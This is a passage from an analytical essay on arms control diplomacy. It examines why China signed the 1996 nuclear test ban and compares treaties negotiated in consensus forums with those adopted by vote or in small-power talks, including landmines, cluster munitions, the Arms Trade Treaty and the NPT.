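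Japan responded by suspending its grant aid to China. After further protests, including a resolution in the Japanese parliament, it froze the grants for the rest of the year. Gill and Medeiros report that some analysts thought China had cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan formally complained about the Lop Nor test site near their borders, and protesters gathered outside Chinese embassies. In December China voted against a UN General Assembly resolution urging a halt to testing.

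France resumed nuclear testing in September 1995 and exploded six devices before stopping in January 1996, which again left China as the only country still testing.

China conducted its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996. Its statement that day said the decision to stop was partly "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". This was an unusually frank admission, but China also had a reason to explain its decision this way, because listening to developing countries looked much better than obeying the United States.

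The sequence in 1996 fits the isolation argument, but the longer record fits it less well. China was the only country testing between late 1992 and September 1995, yet it kept testing and sped up. Between June 1994 and July 1996 it conducted six tests in 25 months, about twice its historical rate. It also tested in July and August, outside its usual season, which Gill and Medeiros interpret as a possible sign of urgency among its military scientists. If isolation affected the testing programme, it probably did so by giving China a deadline rather than by making each test too embarrassing to conduct.

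### What Chinese officials said in private

The best evidence that isolation mattered comes from an argument inside the Chinese government, which Gill and Medeiros reconstructed partly from interviews. The army and the weapons laboratories said China was not technically ready to sign the treaty, though they did not reject it in principle. They expected American scientists to maintain US warheads without testing, using better equipment and far more money than China had. They also feared that future American missile defences could stop the few Chinese warheads that survived a first strike.

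The Foreign Ministry answered that China's image as a responsible great power and its diplomatic freedom of action were at stake. It also argued that a treaty would encourage American and Russian disarmament and help create the peaceful conditions that China's economy needed. Sha was active in making this case to the military leadership. The country's leaders sided with the ministry and rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing.

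Chinese arms control specialists gave Johnston a similar account. They said that the treaty had become a great international trend, and that they felt psychological pressure once the other nuclear powers had committed themselves and the developing world had shown its support. If China had ignored or sabotaged the treaty, they said, it would have been isolated. Johnston thinks the case matters because China's material interests alone do not seem to explain why it accepted a ban that hurt its weapons programme.

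These interviews have an obvious weakness, because the specialists were explaining a past decision to a foreign scholar, and those who had supported the treaty had reason to describe China as responsive to world opinion. The leaders who made the decision may have cared more about something else. Still, the split between the ministry and the military is fairly believable, because the army had lost the argument and gained nothing from this account.

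The Chinese government did not seem to have changed its mind about nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros point out that it justified the decision by citing national interest, not a new belief in cooperative security. In Johnston's terms, this looks like social influence rather than persuasion.

### Had China finished its tests?

The simplest rival explanation is that China signed once it had the test data it needed. It tested throughout the negotiations, made its main concessions once it knew that only one test remained, and signed two months after that test. Gill and Medeiros think China's early demands on peaceful explosions and inspections probably also served to stall the talks while testing continued.

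China may also have been further ahead than foreigners realised. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress alleged that Chinese spies had stolen designs for American warheads. The Chinese government denied it and claimed that its own scientists had learned to build neutron bombs and miniaturised warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If either account is right, the leaders had less to fear from a ban than the army's warnings implied. Eric Arnett of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also noted that modernising warheads had become less important than modernising missiles and other delivery systems, which the treaty did not limit.

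But the army still wanted more tests in 1996, which shows that the leaders stopped earlier than their technical advisers wanted. This doesn't prove that the programme was incomplete, because a weapons laboratory can nearly always think of another useful test. The test series explains the month in which China signed quite well, but it explains less well why China accepted a deadline at all.

France followed a similar schedule, and for France the technical explanation is stronger. When President Jacques Chirac announced the new tests in June 1995, he also promised that France would sign a test ban the following year. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, calls the test series a dramatic violation of France's own moratorium. Chirac had planned up to eight explosions and stopped after six. Worldwide protests may have shortened the series, but he had decided to sign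 before they peaked.

### Was it a favour to Washington?

Sha recalls that the United States "exerted great pressure" on China during the talks, and Gill and Medeiros conclude that good relations with Washington were a key influence on several Chinese arms control decisions. China may have cared far more about the United States than about the other sixty governments taking part.

The United States may even have offered China an incentive to sign. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, relays a New York Times report that William Perry, the US defense secretary, told China in Beijing in 1994 that it could have technology for simulating nuclear tests on computers if it signed. *Coercive Engagement*, a chapter on US policy towards China, maintains instead that Washington succeeded without side payments or material coercion. A second-hand report in an opinion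 article isn't enough to settle the matter. If Perry did make the offer, it didn't work quickly, because China continued to test for almost two years afterwards.

*Coercive Engagement* proposes that the United States and its allies used "rhetorical entrapment", holding Chinese leaders to their public commitments until the leaders could not continue as they were without contradicting themselves. This only partly explains China's 1996 signature. One slogan the chapter cites, China's "peaceful rise", became prominent in 2003, seven years after the signature. But Chinese diplomats had been calling for complete nuclear disarmament for decades, and in 1993 they had promised a treaty by a fixed date. Other delegations could hold them to both. Entrapment depends on an audience that remembers the promise, and a large forum provides one, though a rival could also quote the promise in direct talks.

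The United States did win concessions from China without other governments' help on a different issue. During the 1990s it tried to stop Chinese nuclear and missile exports to Iran by using sanctions, the prospect of better relations and an offer to activate a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear trade. In 1997 China gave written assurances that it would provide no new nuclear assistance to Iran. Gill and Medeiros describe such concessions as grudging, and say that China often interpreted its promises more narrowly than Washington did. So China could make concessions in direct talks when it got something in return. On the test ban, Washington had many other governments behind it and does not seem to have given China much, if anything, in return.

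### Did China expect the treaty to cost little?

A government could sign the test ban at little risk if it expected the treaty never to take effect. China and several other states, including Russia and Britain, insisted that the treaty take effect only after every state able to test had ratified it. India refused to sign and blocked the text in Geneva, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. By the time China signed, it knew that India could keep the treaty out of force indefinitely. The Strategist opinion piece *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames China's stubbornness more than India for the treaty's failure to take effect.

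China probably expected to give up even less when it made its promise in 1993. Gill and Medeiros suggest that its leaders may have believed they could go on testing until the treaty entered into force, or use the exception for peaceful explosions. They lost the exception in 1996 and stopped testing before they signed. China signed even though the amount it expected to give up had grown during the negotiations. This is perhaps the strongest point for the isolation argument, because a state that was joining only because it had little to give up should have become less willing.

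The evidence suggests that China's concern for its standing kept it from prolonging the talks or walking out, while its testing programme determined when it was ready to finish. China never had to choose between isolation and a vital interest, because it already had a working deterrent and all its rivals were accepting the same limit.

### After the signature

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the second country to do so, after the host, the United States. Johnson wrote in 2013 that no signatory had conducted a nuclear test explosion since signing. China had been testing twice a year, so stopping was a substantial change.

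Whatever effect isolation had on China's decision to sign the treaty, it has done very little to bring about ratification. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010) promised to keep promoting ratification, but China has still not ratified. In Sha's personal opinion, American conduct is the reason, and he firmly believes that China would ratify if the United States did. Since the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has not been the only great power outside it, and most critics have directed their complaints at Washington.

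The signature did not secure reliable inspection either. In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out an underground nuclear test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, a US official, said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. China called the allegation "entirely unfounded" and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests.

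According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network found two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the data were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. The network can detect events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far smaller. Yeaw said this was because China had used "decoupling", exploding a device inside a large underground chamber to weaken the shock waves that reach the surrounding rock.

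Rombach and Wirth also treat the charge as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis for a German research institute. American scientists have since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled test and learn how to recognise one, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. An inspection at Lop Nor soon after the event might have revealed more, but no state can demand one until the treaty enters into force.

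## What happens when reluctant powers can block, and when they cannot?

In four arms control negotiations where consensus failed, governments took the same issue to a forum that allowed voting and produced a treaty, but great powers that had objected seldom joined. The Conference on Disarmament abandoned the test ban on 22 August 1996 because India would not accept the text, and the UN General Assembly adopted the same text by vote on 10 September. Governments did the same with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. On landmines and cluster munitions they went further, leaving the consensus forum to write stricter treaties elsewhere.

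| Agreement | Decision rule | Outcome | Which of the P5 joined | Main obligation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amended landmine protocol, 1996 | Consensus | Adopted | All five | Make mines detectable; make scattered mines destroy themselves |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Two-thirds if consensus failed | 121 states signed in December 1997 | Britain, France | Give up anti-personnel mines entirely |
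| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Two-thirds if general agreement failed | 107 states adopted it by acclamation | Britain, France | Give up nearly all cluster munitions |
| Draft cluster munitions protocol, 2011 | Consensus | More than 50 states opposed it | Not adopted | Give up cluster munitions made before 1980 |
| Test ban, 1996 | Consensus, then a vote | 158 for, 3 against, 5 abstentions | All five signed; Britain and France remain ratified | Stop all nuclear explosions |
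| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Consensus, then a vote | 154 for, 3 against, 23 abstentions | Britain, France, China | Check how buyers might use exported weapons |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Vote | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstention | None | Give up nuclear weapons entirely |

### India and the test ban

India wanted the test ban to commit its members to eliminating nuclear weapons within a set period. When the other negotiators refused, India announced that it would not sign. The negotiators then rewrote the article on entry into force so that the treaty needed ratification by 44 named states, including India. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, called this "implied coercion", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). India proposed using the equivalent article from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have let the treaty take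 effect without India, but the negotiators rejected that too. The clause made India less willing to sign, the opposite of what the negotiators may have hoped.

No great power openly used India's opposition as cover for its own. The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests* reported that all five declared nuclear powers supported the text. The news agency IPS thought the five might take it to the General Assembly themselves, but Australia eventually did so. The UN General Assembly's voting record, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996), lists all five among the 158 states in favour. Only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

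Moving the treaty to New York therefore overrode India, a weaker state, with the great powers' approval. The Assembly adopted the Geneva text unaltered, so the move did not change the treaty's depth. India could still keep the treaty from taking effect.

Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador who brought the treaty to the Assembly, said the vote had made it much more difficult for any country to test, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Australia* (1996). Twenty months later India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan, which had voted for the treaty, followed within weeks. India's near-total isolation in the vote does not seem to have mattered much.

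Shah also accused the treaty's supporters of a double standard. Most members of the Conference on Disarmament had wanted a committee to negotiate nuclear disarmament, but one or two countries had vetoed it. The majority had accepted that veto rather than going to the UN General Assembly in New York to get around it. His complaint had some merit, because a consensus rule is much easier to bypass when the great powers also want to bypass it.

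### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty covers exports of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. A member may not approve an export if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Before approving any other export, it must assess the risk of serious abuses. Each government makes this assessment itself, so one that already screens its arms sales has to change little. The American delegate described the treaty as a minimum standard that countries could exceed.

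On 28 March 2013 the president of the conference negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty ruled that there was no consensus, because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty despite their votes against it, as the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes' to Arms Trade* recounts. The United States, Britain and France voted for it, while China, Russia and India abstained.

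Russia and China revealed more about their positions in the vote than they had under the consensus rule. Russia's delegate said his government was ready "not to object" to the treaty but could not give it "unambiguous support". Russia could hold that position at the conference by staying silent, but in the Assembly it had to choose how to vote. China said it opposed pushing through a text without consensus and that some of its own concerns remained unresolved. Nobody can tell whether either would have blocked the treaty in March if three much less powerful states had not blocked it first.

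Under the UN General Assembly's rules, China could object to the procedure but could not block the Arms Trade Treaty, and it joined in July 2020. The text was the same one it had declined to support seven years earlier, so the case meets the requirement that a state accept terms no weaker than those it refused.

The isolation argument is worse at explaining when China joined the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States had signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that he was pulling out. Russia had never signed. China therefore joined just as staying out became less isolating for a great power, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

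Competition for status fits better. With Washington leaving, China could look better by joining. South China Morning Post's *US is shunning its responsibilities on arms control* (2020), an editorial, made that comparison and called membership "what is expected of a responsible world power". According to an analysis in The Diplomat, China had probably joined as much to get access to advanced technology as to be a good global citizen, since most Western states refuse to sell it military equipment. Either way, the seven-year delay shows that a great power that abstains in a voting forum can change its mind later, because a treaty exists for it to join. A count of signatures at the time would miss this advantage.

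The American reversal shows that a state that votes for a treaty may not join it. The United States supported the treaty in the Assembly and signed it within months, but the Senate had not approved it when the next administration renounced it.

### Landmines in Geneva and Oslo

In the Arms Trade Treaty and the test ban, one text passed through two forums. With landmines, each forum produced its own text.

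CCW members spent two years revising the convention's landmine protocol and finished in Geneva on 3 May 1996. Nearly half of the 51 states at the final session supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but decisions required consensus, so they could not get one adopted over other states' objections. *Third Session of the Review Conference* (2010), a report on the talks, calls the resulting restrictions "minimal". Mines had to be detectable, and mines scattered from the air or by artillery outside marked minefields had to destroy themselves after 30 days. States could take nine years to meet these requirements and could continue to produce, export and use long-lived mines.

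This suited the great powers. A US Senate report shows that before the conference Washington had asked for detectable mines, self-destruct devices and marked minefields. At the closing session, according to the United Nations record, Russia's delegate welcomed the protocol as a compromise but added his government's own interpretation of it. All five permanent members of the Security Council eventually accepted the protocol.

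Canada responded by inviting supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other delegations by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban at that point, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), but 121 signed the treaty fourteen months later.

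Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In June 1997, a conference in Brussels asked governments to sign a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban, and 97 of the 156 states attending did. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo that September, where two thirds of them could settle a dispute if they could not reach consensus.

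At the Oslo conference, the United States tried to add three exceptions to the treaty. The first would cover Korea, where mines help defend the border with the North. The second would cover mines packed into mixed weapons systems, and the third would cover mines that one country kept on another's territory. The conference discussed the Korean exception at length but rejected all three. Delegates also considered a transition period during which any state could delay carrying out the treaty, but they dropped the idea when the United States said this would not be enough for it to join early.

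The mine ban is a fairly clean test of the isolation argument. The United States took part in the negotiations and made specific, public objections, but it could not block the treaty. Nearly a hundred governments, including close allies, had already committed themselves to a ban, and the United States still refused to sign. Russia and China also stayed out, so it was not alone, but it seems to have refused mainly because it thought it needed the mines in Korea.

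Maslen and Herby, who were in the Red Cross delegation at Oslo, welcomed the return to writing the laws of war without a consensus rule. But they still saw value in the Geneva protocol, which remained the only treaty with specific rules on anti-vehicle mines and set at least some limits for the states that would not accept a ban.

### Cluster munitions

The same split opened over cluster munitions ten years later. In November 2006 the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a binding agreement, and on the last day of their conference Norway announced that it would start talks elsewhere. In Oslo the following February, 46 states committed to a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012). In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted it by acclamation, though they could have held a vote.

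Norway's rival talks moved the United States to negotiate, but the forum it chose was the CCW, where it had a veto. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by a British campaign group, says that Washington reversed its position in 2007 in reaction to Norway's talks and called for negotiations in Geneva. This looks like a real effect of forum choice, since a great power that had refused to negotiate agreed to do so once others had shown that they would go ahead without it.

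Britain went further. Two days before the end of the Dublin conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown told his negotiators to support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those that British forces were using. A British diplomat told Arms Control Today that London wanted to be "in front of the international movement". That is some evidence that standing mattered, but the negotiators had also made it easier for Britain to agree. Arms Control Today's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* (2008) describes two concessions:

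- Members may fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, as long as they don't expressly ask for them when the choice is theirs alone.
- The ban exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself.

Without the first concession, Britain might have had to choose between the treaty and its military alliance with the United States. The Dublin text was still far stricter than any proposal in Geneva, and Britain gave up weapons it had in service. This is probably the best example of a permanent Security Council member changing its position in a forum where it had no veto. But Britain had been a half-willing participant from early on, and the United States, Russia and China never came to Dublin.

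### When supporters of a ban use the veto

The CCW talks on cluster munitions ended in November 2011. The draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones, giving states up to 12 extra years to comply if their newer weapons did not meet the safety requirements. The United States strongly supported it. China, Russia, India, Israel and South Korea at least tacitly accepted it, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*. On the last day, more than 50 states opposed the draft, most prominently states that had joined the 2008 ban on these weapons, and it failed without a vote.

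This reversed the usual roles. The great powers were willing to join, and the states that wanted stricter rules blocked the agreement.

The United States argued that the protocol was the only chance to put the main users and producers under binding rules. Washington said the 1980 cutoff alone would bar it from using more than two million of its own weapons. A Danish diplomat had made a similar argument in 2008, noting that countries with more than 90 per cent of the world's stockpile had stayed out of the Oslo process.

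The objectors replied that the protocol would barely change what those countries did. Arms Control Today reported that American policy already matched or exceeded many of the protocol's requirements. One diplomat doubted that anyone still planned to use munitions more than thirty years old, in which case giving them up would save few civilians. In return, countries that had joined the ban would have had to endorse a treaty that permitted newer weapons they had already outlawed. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian official, called this a "seal of approval for continued use". In *Cluster Bombs* (2011), Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned for the ban, treated the protocol's defeat as a victory.

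Whether the objectors were right to reject the 2011 protocol depends on whether the older cluster munitions it would have banned would otherwise have been used, and on how much the Convention on Cluster Munitions influenced countries outside it. If that influence was weak, the objectors gave up a modest restraint on the largest arsenals to protect a standard that the owners of those arsenals ignored. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions heavily since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. The objectors' decision now looks worse than it did in 2011, although the protocol would have allowed many of the same weapons.

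### Fissile material and the nuclear weapons ban

India blocked the test ban treaty after its text was finished, so Australia could take the text to New York. Pakistan's veto over a treaty on fissile material comes earlier, before negotiations can start, so there is no text to take to another forum.

Pakistan says it will agree to talks only if the treaty covers the stocks that India has already produced. Some suspect that China encourages Pakistan's veto. Meier and Staack note that China regards Pakistan as a counterweight to India and supplies it with civilian nuclear technology, but neither fact shows that the suspicion is right.

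A majority could try to open talks on a fissile material ban in a forum that votes, but a treaty without Pakistan, India and China would leave out most of the countries whose production it was supposed to end. It would mostly bind states that would give up nothing by joining, since the United States, Russia, Britain and France all say they have already stopped producing fissile material for weapons. A partial ban on landmines, by contrast, still means that the members' own soldiers lay fewer mines.

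Supporters of nuclear disarmament accepted a similar limitation. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to open negotiations on banning nuclear weapons, roughly what Shah had accused the great powers of preventing in Geneva. Four of the five great powers voted against holding the talks and China abstained, but all five stayed away. The conference adopted the treaty in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

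The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined. On paper it is the deepest of these agreements, but nearly all its members had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so it would require a large change in policy only if a nuclear-armed state joined.

### Do bans restrain states that stay outside?

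Supporters of these bans argue that counting members misses much of their effect, because a great power may stop using a weapon without signing once most countries treat it as illegitimate. Maslen and Herby cite the ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets, which the great majority of states have observed even though two major powers voted against it at The Hague in 1899.

The landmine ban strongly supported this argument for about fifteen years. Arms Control Today reported in 2008 that production and trade of anti-personnel mines had essentially ceased since 1997, and that most of the big producers outside the treaty had generally stopped laying new ones. Casualties fell from about 25,000 a year in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026). They also fell because several mine-ridden wars had ended and clearance teams were removing old mines, but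 the decline in trade and production is harder to explain without the ban.

American policy is the most detailed evidence about a great power, and it points both ways:

- In 2014 President Obama committed the United States to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula.
- In 2020 President Trump cancelled that commitment, as the trade publication Army Technology reported.
- In June 2022 President Biden restored it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* describes his policy as aligning American use outside Korea with the treaty's main provisions.
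- In November 2024 Biden approved sending the mines to Ukraine despite his own policy against transfers, according to Mutalov (2024), in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. He agreed to a second batch twelve days later, as the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts.
- On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, reversed Biden's policy. Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that his aims included lifting the geographic limits on use. His Department of War memo called for a new policy within 90 days.

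The United States refused to join the mine ban treaty twice but voluntarily adopted most of its rules, which is hard to explain if the ban had no influence on non-members. Both times it adopted them, however, it kept the exception for Korea that the Oslo conference had refused to grant, so it moved only to roughly the position it had asked for in 1997. Without a treaty obligation, a new president could also drop the policy with a memo. Changes in the policy followed American elections much more closely than changes in the treaty's membership.

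The United States acted similarly on cluster munitions. In July 2008, two months after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon said that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. It abandoned that deadline in 2017.

Countries outside the treaty have shown less restraint when at war. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea have also used them recently, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which lists 15 countries outside the treaty that produce the mines or keep the option to do so. Open-source researchers have found signs that American forces may have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Those were anti-vehicle mines, which the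 treaty doesn't ban. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the third annual rise in a row, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

The great powers may therefore have held back earlier partly because they did not need mines. A ban can probably make it more politically damaging to use mines that an army considers marginally useful, but it did little to stop Russia from using mines once it was fighting a long land war.

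### European withdrawals

Russia's refusal to join the landmine ban has also affected the treaty's members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia. Polish officials argued that obeying the ban while Russia ignored it created a dangerous military imbalance, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention to deploy its own production*. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban, in March 2025.

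These are the first withdrawals from the landmine ban. They suggest that a power outside a treaty can also put pressure on its members, which the isolation argument leaves out. A small state next to a hostile great power may care more about that power's weapons than about the approval of 160 other governments.

Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, a rule negotiators wrote in 1997 because they worried that a state would leave just when the treaty mattered most. Ukraine therefore had no lawful way to leave, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. It has since produced and used new mines. The other members rejected the suspension, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, but this did not change Ukraine's conduct. Simone Wisotzki, a German peace researcher quoted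 by Último Segundo, called the European departures "a dangerous precedent" for other members under threat.

The treaty still has 162 members and is gaining some while losing others. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict and even though its only two neighbours, Israel and Syria, are not members. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents this as an example for other countries. But Lebanon says it has never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, and it has spent years clearing them from its land, so it had much less to give up than Poland or Finland thought they did.

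## When did talks among a few powers succeed where a large forum had failed?

The United States and the Soviet Union privately settled the hardest parts of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (which Britain helped negotiate), the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention after wider talks on all three subjects had stalled. But private talks between the same governments had also failed, sometimes for years. They succeeded only once both sides wanted a treaty and one of them had dropped a demand the other could not accept.

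### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international agency would control atomic energy and inspect its use, and no great power could veto the punishment of governments that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up only when the controls were working. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed before controls were in place.

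The commission had only twelve members, but it could hold votes, and Baruch wanted one. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that most members opposed his demand for an immediate showdown. He got his vote on 30 December, after 82 meetings. Ten members approved the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that the report then went to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and the plan got no further.

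The Soviet Union had only one ally in the commission, but it discounted the majority against it and did not yield. According to a report in the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates later complained that Washington would run the control agency through "the voting majority on which they could always count". They also defended their position with a resolution from another large forum, the General Assembly, arguing that the plan contradicted what it had resolved in December 1946. A UN committee had adopted that resolution unanimously, with most of the wording that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had proposed.

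Private talks would probably have failed too. Stalin was rushing to build his own bomb, and the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says that he and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The plan's failure is good evidence that a majority cannot shame a great power out of a vital weapons programme, but it is little help in judging whether a smaller forum would have done better.

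### Three powers agree on a partial test ban

Negotiators sought a nuclear test ban in forums of several sizes. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began three-way talks in 1958. Five NATO and five Warsaw Pact states opened a wider disarmament conference in March 1960, but the Soviet delegation walked out in June. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries joined the ten in a new Eighteen-Nation Committee in Geneva, where the three testing powers formed a subcommittee. One American diplomat recalls in ADST's collection *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016) that the subcommittee made no progress and "petered out".

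The group of three had done no better alone. The Soviet Union left the group's talks in January 1962 after 353 meetings, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The main dispute was over underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States requested 20. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three.

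That June, Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed in secret messages to hold high-level talks in Moscow. The talks opened on 15 July, and the three powers had a text within ten days. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had since frightened both superpowers, and this probably mattered more than the number of delegations.

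The General Assembly had passed a dozen resolutions calling for an end to tests, so the three powers were partly answering the large forum's demand. Their treaty was much weaker than the comprehensive ban many governments wanted. The National Security Archive argues that it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

More than a hundred other governments signed the treaty, but France and China refused and have never joined. China called it an attempt to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly", according to Defense One. China had not yet tested a bomb, and France had tested its first only in 1960, so both would have given up more than the three founders, which had already conducted hundreds of tests. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

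The founders had expected China to stay out. Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the Soviet Union, writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Americans insisted on a right to withdraw so that they could resume testing if China's weapons programme made it necessary.

### The private bargain behind the NPT

In August 1965 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Committee a draft treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union submitted its own draft to the General Assembly in September, and the two drafts conflicted over NATO. The United States was considering a "multilateral force", a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several allies, including West Germany, would own and operate together. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed this.

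The United States and the Soviet Union broke the deadlock in private. In July 1966, the US government told its negotiator in Geneva, Adrian Fisher, to show his Soviet counterpart a possible wording as a personal idea, so that neither government would have to defend it if it failed. In September the two foreign ministers met twice in New York and set up a working group, which usually met in an American delegate's hotel room at the Waldorf-Astoria. By Christmas the group had almost finished the treaty's first two articles.

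Under the treaty, nuclear powers would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out the multilateral force. The bargain also included an unwritten understanding that the treaty would not mention NATO's existing arrangements, under which allies hosted American weapons and consulted on nuclear planning. The Soviet Union could tolerate this as long as the United States kept control of the weapons.

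Neither side could easily have made this trade in front of West Germany. Even though the talks were private, President Johnson rejected an early version because he feared it would divide NATO, and the West German ambassador went to the State Department in October to ask about "conflicting information" on the talks. The unwritten part of the trade has also caused trouble since. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), NPT members increasingly discuss nuclear sharing at their review meetings. States that had no part in the private understanding have little reason to feel bound by it.

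### What other states changed in the NPT

The negotiations returned to Geneva in February 1967. The committee there worked by consensus, but the United States and the Soviet Union were its permanent co-chairs and wrote the drafts. They also controlled information. An American document published by the National Security Archive shows that they agreed not to send the UN a progress report while the talks were at a critical stage.

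On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs separately submitted identical drafts. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, the UN's record of that year, says that all the members welcomed the drafts but many asked for changes.

| Subject | What other states asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Mexico wanted a binding article that listed specific steps; Romania wanted action within five years | A binding promise to negotiate in good faith, with no list and no deadline |
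| Nuclear energy | Mexico wanted a legal duty on advanced countries to help others | A duty to facilitate exchanges of equipment, materials and information |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Brazil and India wanted the right to build their own devices | A promise that nuclear powers would make the benefits available cheaply |
| Inspections | Sweden wanted them to extend gradually to the nuclear powers' civilian plants | Compulsory inspections only for states without nuclear weapons |
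| Duration | Italy wanted a fixed term, after which members could leave | A conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend the treaty |
| Security | Romania wanted a promise not to attack members that had no nuclear weapons | A separate Security Council resolution and declarations, outside the treaty |

Mexico had the most success in changing the co-chairs' draft. The first version mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which states a treaty's aims but creates no duties. Mexico proposed a full article on disarmament, and the co-chairs adopted it without its list of measures. Sweden then persuaded them to name nuclear disarmament specifically and to call for early action. None of these changes affected the bargain over NATO.

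The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament also had little time to consider the final joint draft. According to its record, Brazil's delegate complained mildly that the draft had arrived on 11 March 1968, four days before the session was due to end.

### The General Assembly and the first members

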